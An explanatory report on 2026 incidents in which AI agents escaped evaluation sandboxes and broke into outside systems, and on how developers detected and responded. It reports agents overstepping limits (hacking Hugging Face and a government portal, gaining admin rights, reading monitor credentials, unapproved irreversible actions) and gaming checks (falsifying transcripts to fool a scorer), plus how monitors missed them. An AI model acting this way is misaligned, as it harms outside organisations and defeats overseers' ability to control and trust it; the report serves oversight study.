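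Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This leaves the hardest decisions to people, who missed most of the dangerous commands in the company's own test. For a deletion like the shop's, a program that checks the command against what the data owner authorized would be safer, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

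## Incidents of 2026 in which the evidence was recorded but not acted on

In 2026, agents run by two AI developers broke into other organisations' systems. Unlike in a planted test, no one knew in advance what staff should notice. The agents left records of the break-ins on the developers' own computers, but the developers took between about a week and seven months to recognise what had happened.

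Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts, mainly OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and a series of posts that began with Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Documents tabled in the Australian parliament supply many of the dates concerning a government portal.

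| Case | Action | First recorded signal | Discovery | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Staff saw related activity around 26 May; security alert on 27 June | 20 July, after Hugging Face's own disclosure on 16 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI agent, Services Australia | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Record of the run; no known alert | By 12 August | 10 September |
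| Anthropic, three intrusions | From April | Transcripts of the runs; no known alert | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still out of reach on 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | January | Transcript of the run; no known alert | August | Done, but date not published |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | No known alert | 28 September | Public report on 9 October |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

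OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face while they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but all of them could use a shared server that supplied software packages.

Agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on that server on 12 May, when one asked for a missing file. Over the following weeks, the notes grew into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did, but concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

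On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

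A better log would probably not have changed that decision, since the staff already knew which evaluation was responsible and roughly what the agents were doing. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. Hacking is normal in a test of hacking ability, so the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. They may also have had no rule that made contact between supposedly isolated agents a reason to stop. OpenAI has since started to define which behaviours require escalation, which suggests that the rules were unclear.

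The server failed late on 4 July under the load of the agents' activity. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed a credential the agents had shared and blocked the flaw the agents had exploited. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

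According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point that the message board existed or how much it mattered. The people who handled the June alert had identified the board eight days earlier.

The repair fixed one flaw but did not change the agents' behaviour. They regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and had a new message board that afternoon. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, using credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software. They copied four private code repositories and some other internal data.

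Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered its own agents' involvement partly by luck, after an alert on 19 July about a separate attack on its research infrastructure, which had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after that alert. Meanwhile, the agents extended their control and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. A second writer is much less useful if the monitored agents can obtain its credentials.

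On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also come across the storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. Within about a day of the alert, the two companies compared their records and made a connection that neither had made from its own. Most of that evidence had existed since 13 July.

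The failure to compare records fits this case best of the four causes, but doesn't fully explain it. People read the June alert and understood much of it, but they weren't required to stop the run and had no reliable way to pass on what they had learned.

### Anthropic's evaluation runs

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar, and it stopped all the evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, across six of 141,006 runs, in which Claude had broken into three organisations' systems.

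These agents could reach the internet without escaping the evaluation environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environment, had left the connection open. The prompt told Claude that there was no connection and set no limits on where it could look for the secret information it had to capture. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. A written scope in the prompt might have corrected this mistake.

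Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and it acknowledges that both it and Irregular could have reviewed them, or the network logs, more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. Anthropic hasn't published its sample sizes.

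The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed either. The fastest response came from PyPI, the public registry of Python software, to which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The removal limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to the open connection.

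It is also unclear whether anyone was responsible for checking the evidence. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, US lawmakers asked Anthropic for the second time whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic's reply to their 10 August letter had not addressed the question. If there were no network logs, Anthropic and Irregular need to start recording them, but if the logs went unread, someone needs to be assigned to read them.

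### A fourth intrusion and a larger search

The July search missed a fourth intrusion, carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the intrusion in those runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and before METR had read anything.

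Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subordinate agents and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed these in a second pass. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

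This is much better evidence than the July search, but it doesn't establish that there were only four intrusions. Finding all four known cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 40%. Any intrusion the first pass missed would not have reached the second. The second-pass reviewer also came from the same family of models as the agents, so it may share some of their blind spots.

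A search for intrusions can also miss other unauthorised actions. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic found out on 28 September, 72 days later. The tip ended up marked as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Submitting a form on a public website doesn't involve breaking in, and a single request of this kind looks like ordinary browsing unless the reviewer knows that the agent had no permission to send it.

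After a longer investigation, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the first three intrusions. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It now thinks that reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic says it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. Dai and colleagues had found that AI readers made a similar mistake by counting an agent's narration as corroboration.

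### Services Australia

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Services Australia, the government agency that administers the country's public health insurance, Medicare. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal had blocked the agent's access to certain information, and the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

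The delay attracted more criticism than the damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. In Australian time, the breach happened on 19 June and OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days later. The delay had two parts, with different explanations.

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the case for up to 54 days. The company found it in a review of past runs that it started after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that it is better to inform people "even with partial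 information".

OpenAI had sent the warning to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not find it until almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach (*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). The published accounts don't establish whether the portal failed to log the agent's requests in enough detail or logged them and nobody looked.

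Searching old records on this scale is slow and expensive. OpenAI is going through about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). One of its models had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a security evaluation, after a configuration error gave it internet access.

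The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute itself reported the incident on 4 August. Its testers knew the model was online, so they had a reason to watch its traffic, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had believed there was no traffic to watch. Anthropic's summary of the case doesn't include the time to detection or containment, so it isn't enough to judge how much this difference matters.

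### The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but provided free use of its models.

METR published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI describes the agents' motive as finding or stealing the solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

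The terms of METR's review left out the questions that matter most for oversight. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the signals in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR's task was to study the agents' behaviour, so its report cannot be used to check OpenAI's account of why staff let the run continue on 27 June.

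OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, but readers cannot verify this. One visible effect is that OpenAI limited the public version to thirty quoted passages of the agents' original reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100.

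The amount of material was a bigger practical problem, because three people could not read METR's roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts in six days. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they note that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The return visits helped. For much of the investigation, the team thought a term that appeared throughout the messages referred to a project phase, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

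About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages that agents had successfully falsified, always on a small scale. If METR evaluated all 1,300, that is roughly 90 transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers, so they tried to change what it would see. Gans and Holden's model predicts that agents will do this when they expect a check and can alter the evidence.

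OpenAI also reports that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts that METR received. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope, so the question remains open, though an independent record of the commands that ran would answer it.

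An obvious objection to these terms is that the company under investigation chose the period, supplied the data and could strike out text. METR also needs companies to let it in again. In a footnote, it acknowledges that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside researchers influenced its judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction. It says that it nevertheless stands by its substantive claims, and that OpenAI was very forthcoming and set a strong precedent.

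That reply is reasonable up to a point. OpenAI did provide more data when METR pointed out gaps, and the published findings are unflattering. But a reader can't tell which judgement calls were decided in OpenAI's favour. The investigators met one of the standards set out earlier for independent review, because they had not taken or approved the actions, but they did not meet another, because they did not control their own access to the records.

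METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. This could allow METR to ask who was supposed to be reading the logs, which it could not do at OpenAI.

### How far the cases generalise

Most of these incidents happened in evaluations or other internal research, where the developers had switched off safeguards that their products normally have. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the harness and instructions that its products use. The intrusions are therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same.

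Other companies may not have the same lapses in review. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on employees' use of coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. Anthropic likewise says its security work had overlooked evaluations. A company that uses an agent on its production database might watch it more closely, or might not monitor it at all.

Fewer details are public about cases from ordinary use. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. This case resembles the shop's deleted table more closely than the attack on Hugging Face does, but one anecdote cannot show how common such actions are.

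These accounts include only discovered cases. Six runs in 141,006 is not an overall incident rate, because Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs as ones in which the models could have had internet access, and its search missed at least one other intrusion. The figure of more than 100 organisations is a count of notices sent, for incidents of very different severity.

Successful interventions are also missing, because a company has little reason to publish a report when a member of staff stops a suspicious run within ten minutes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its responders received in June or how many were harmless. If hundreds were harmless, the decision of 27 June is easier to understand, since stopping every flagged run would disrupt a lot of harmless work, but the decision looks much worse if only a few were.

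### What the companies changed

Both developers have restricted internet access and strengthened the isolation of their test environments. They have also changed how they monitor their agents and respond to alerts, which is more relevant to the delays.

OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions to all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was the opposite, and the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, and clearer rules about who may pause a run and who notifies outsiders.

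Anthropic has built a classifier that watches high-risk evaluations in real time. When an agent tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic now also asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. The tester's monitor should receive the same statement so that it can check the agent's actions against what was allowed. The earlier prompts did not include such a statement.

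The evidence that these controls work consists mainly of tests on the incidents that prompted them.

| Control | Result, according to the company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning | Would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion |
| OpenAI's automated review of tool calls | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Anthropic's live blocking monitors | Reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents |
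| Anthropic's automated check from Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three main incidents |
| Anthropic's new monitors for finished transcripts | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The monitor in the last row failed because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was a simulation and that its actions therefore did no real harm. Claude Code's automated check does not receive the agent's explanations, but it also missed one of the three incidents, so hiding the reasoning from a monitor does not fully solve the problem.

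These tests show that the new controls can recognise attacks the companies already know about. They are weaker evidence that the controls can recognise new ones, and the companies have not published false-alarm rates with the results. Anthropic also ran its monitors over recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had escaped its isolated environment to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, none of which led to a compromise elsewhere. This is modest evidence that the monitors find problems before they become incidents.

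OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the intrusion and saw related activity more than six weeks before it. OpenAI's claim of a day's warning should be weighed against those earlier signs. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, so the 30-minute rule probably matters more than the monitor. OpenAI has not reported any drills or live cases that show staff following the rule.

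Anthropic's experience with its training environments suggests that the rule will be hard to apply. During a freeze that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI's responders will also be tempted to dismiss alerts that interrupt an expensive run, and "conclusively false" leaves them some room for interpretation.
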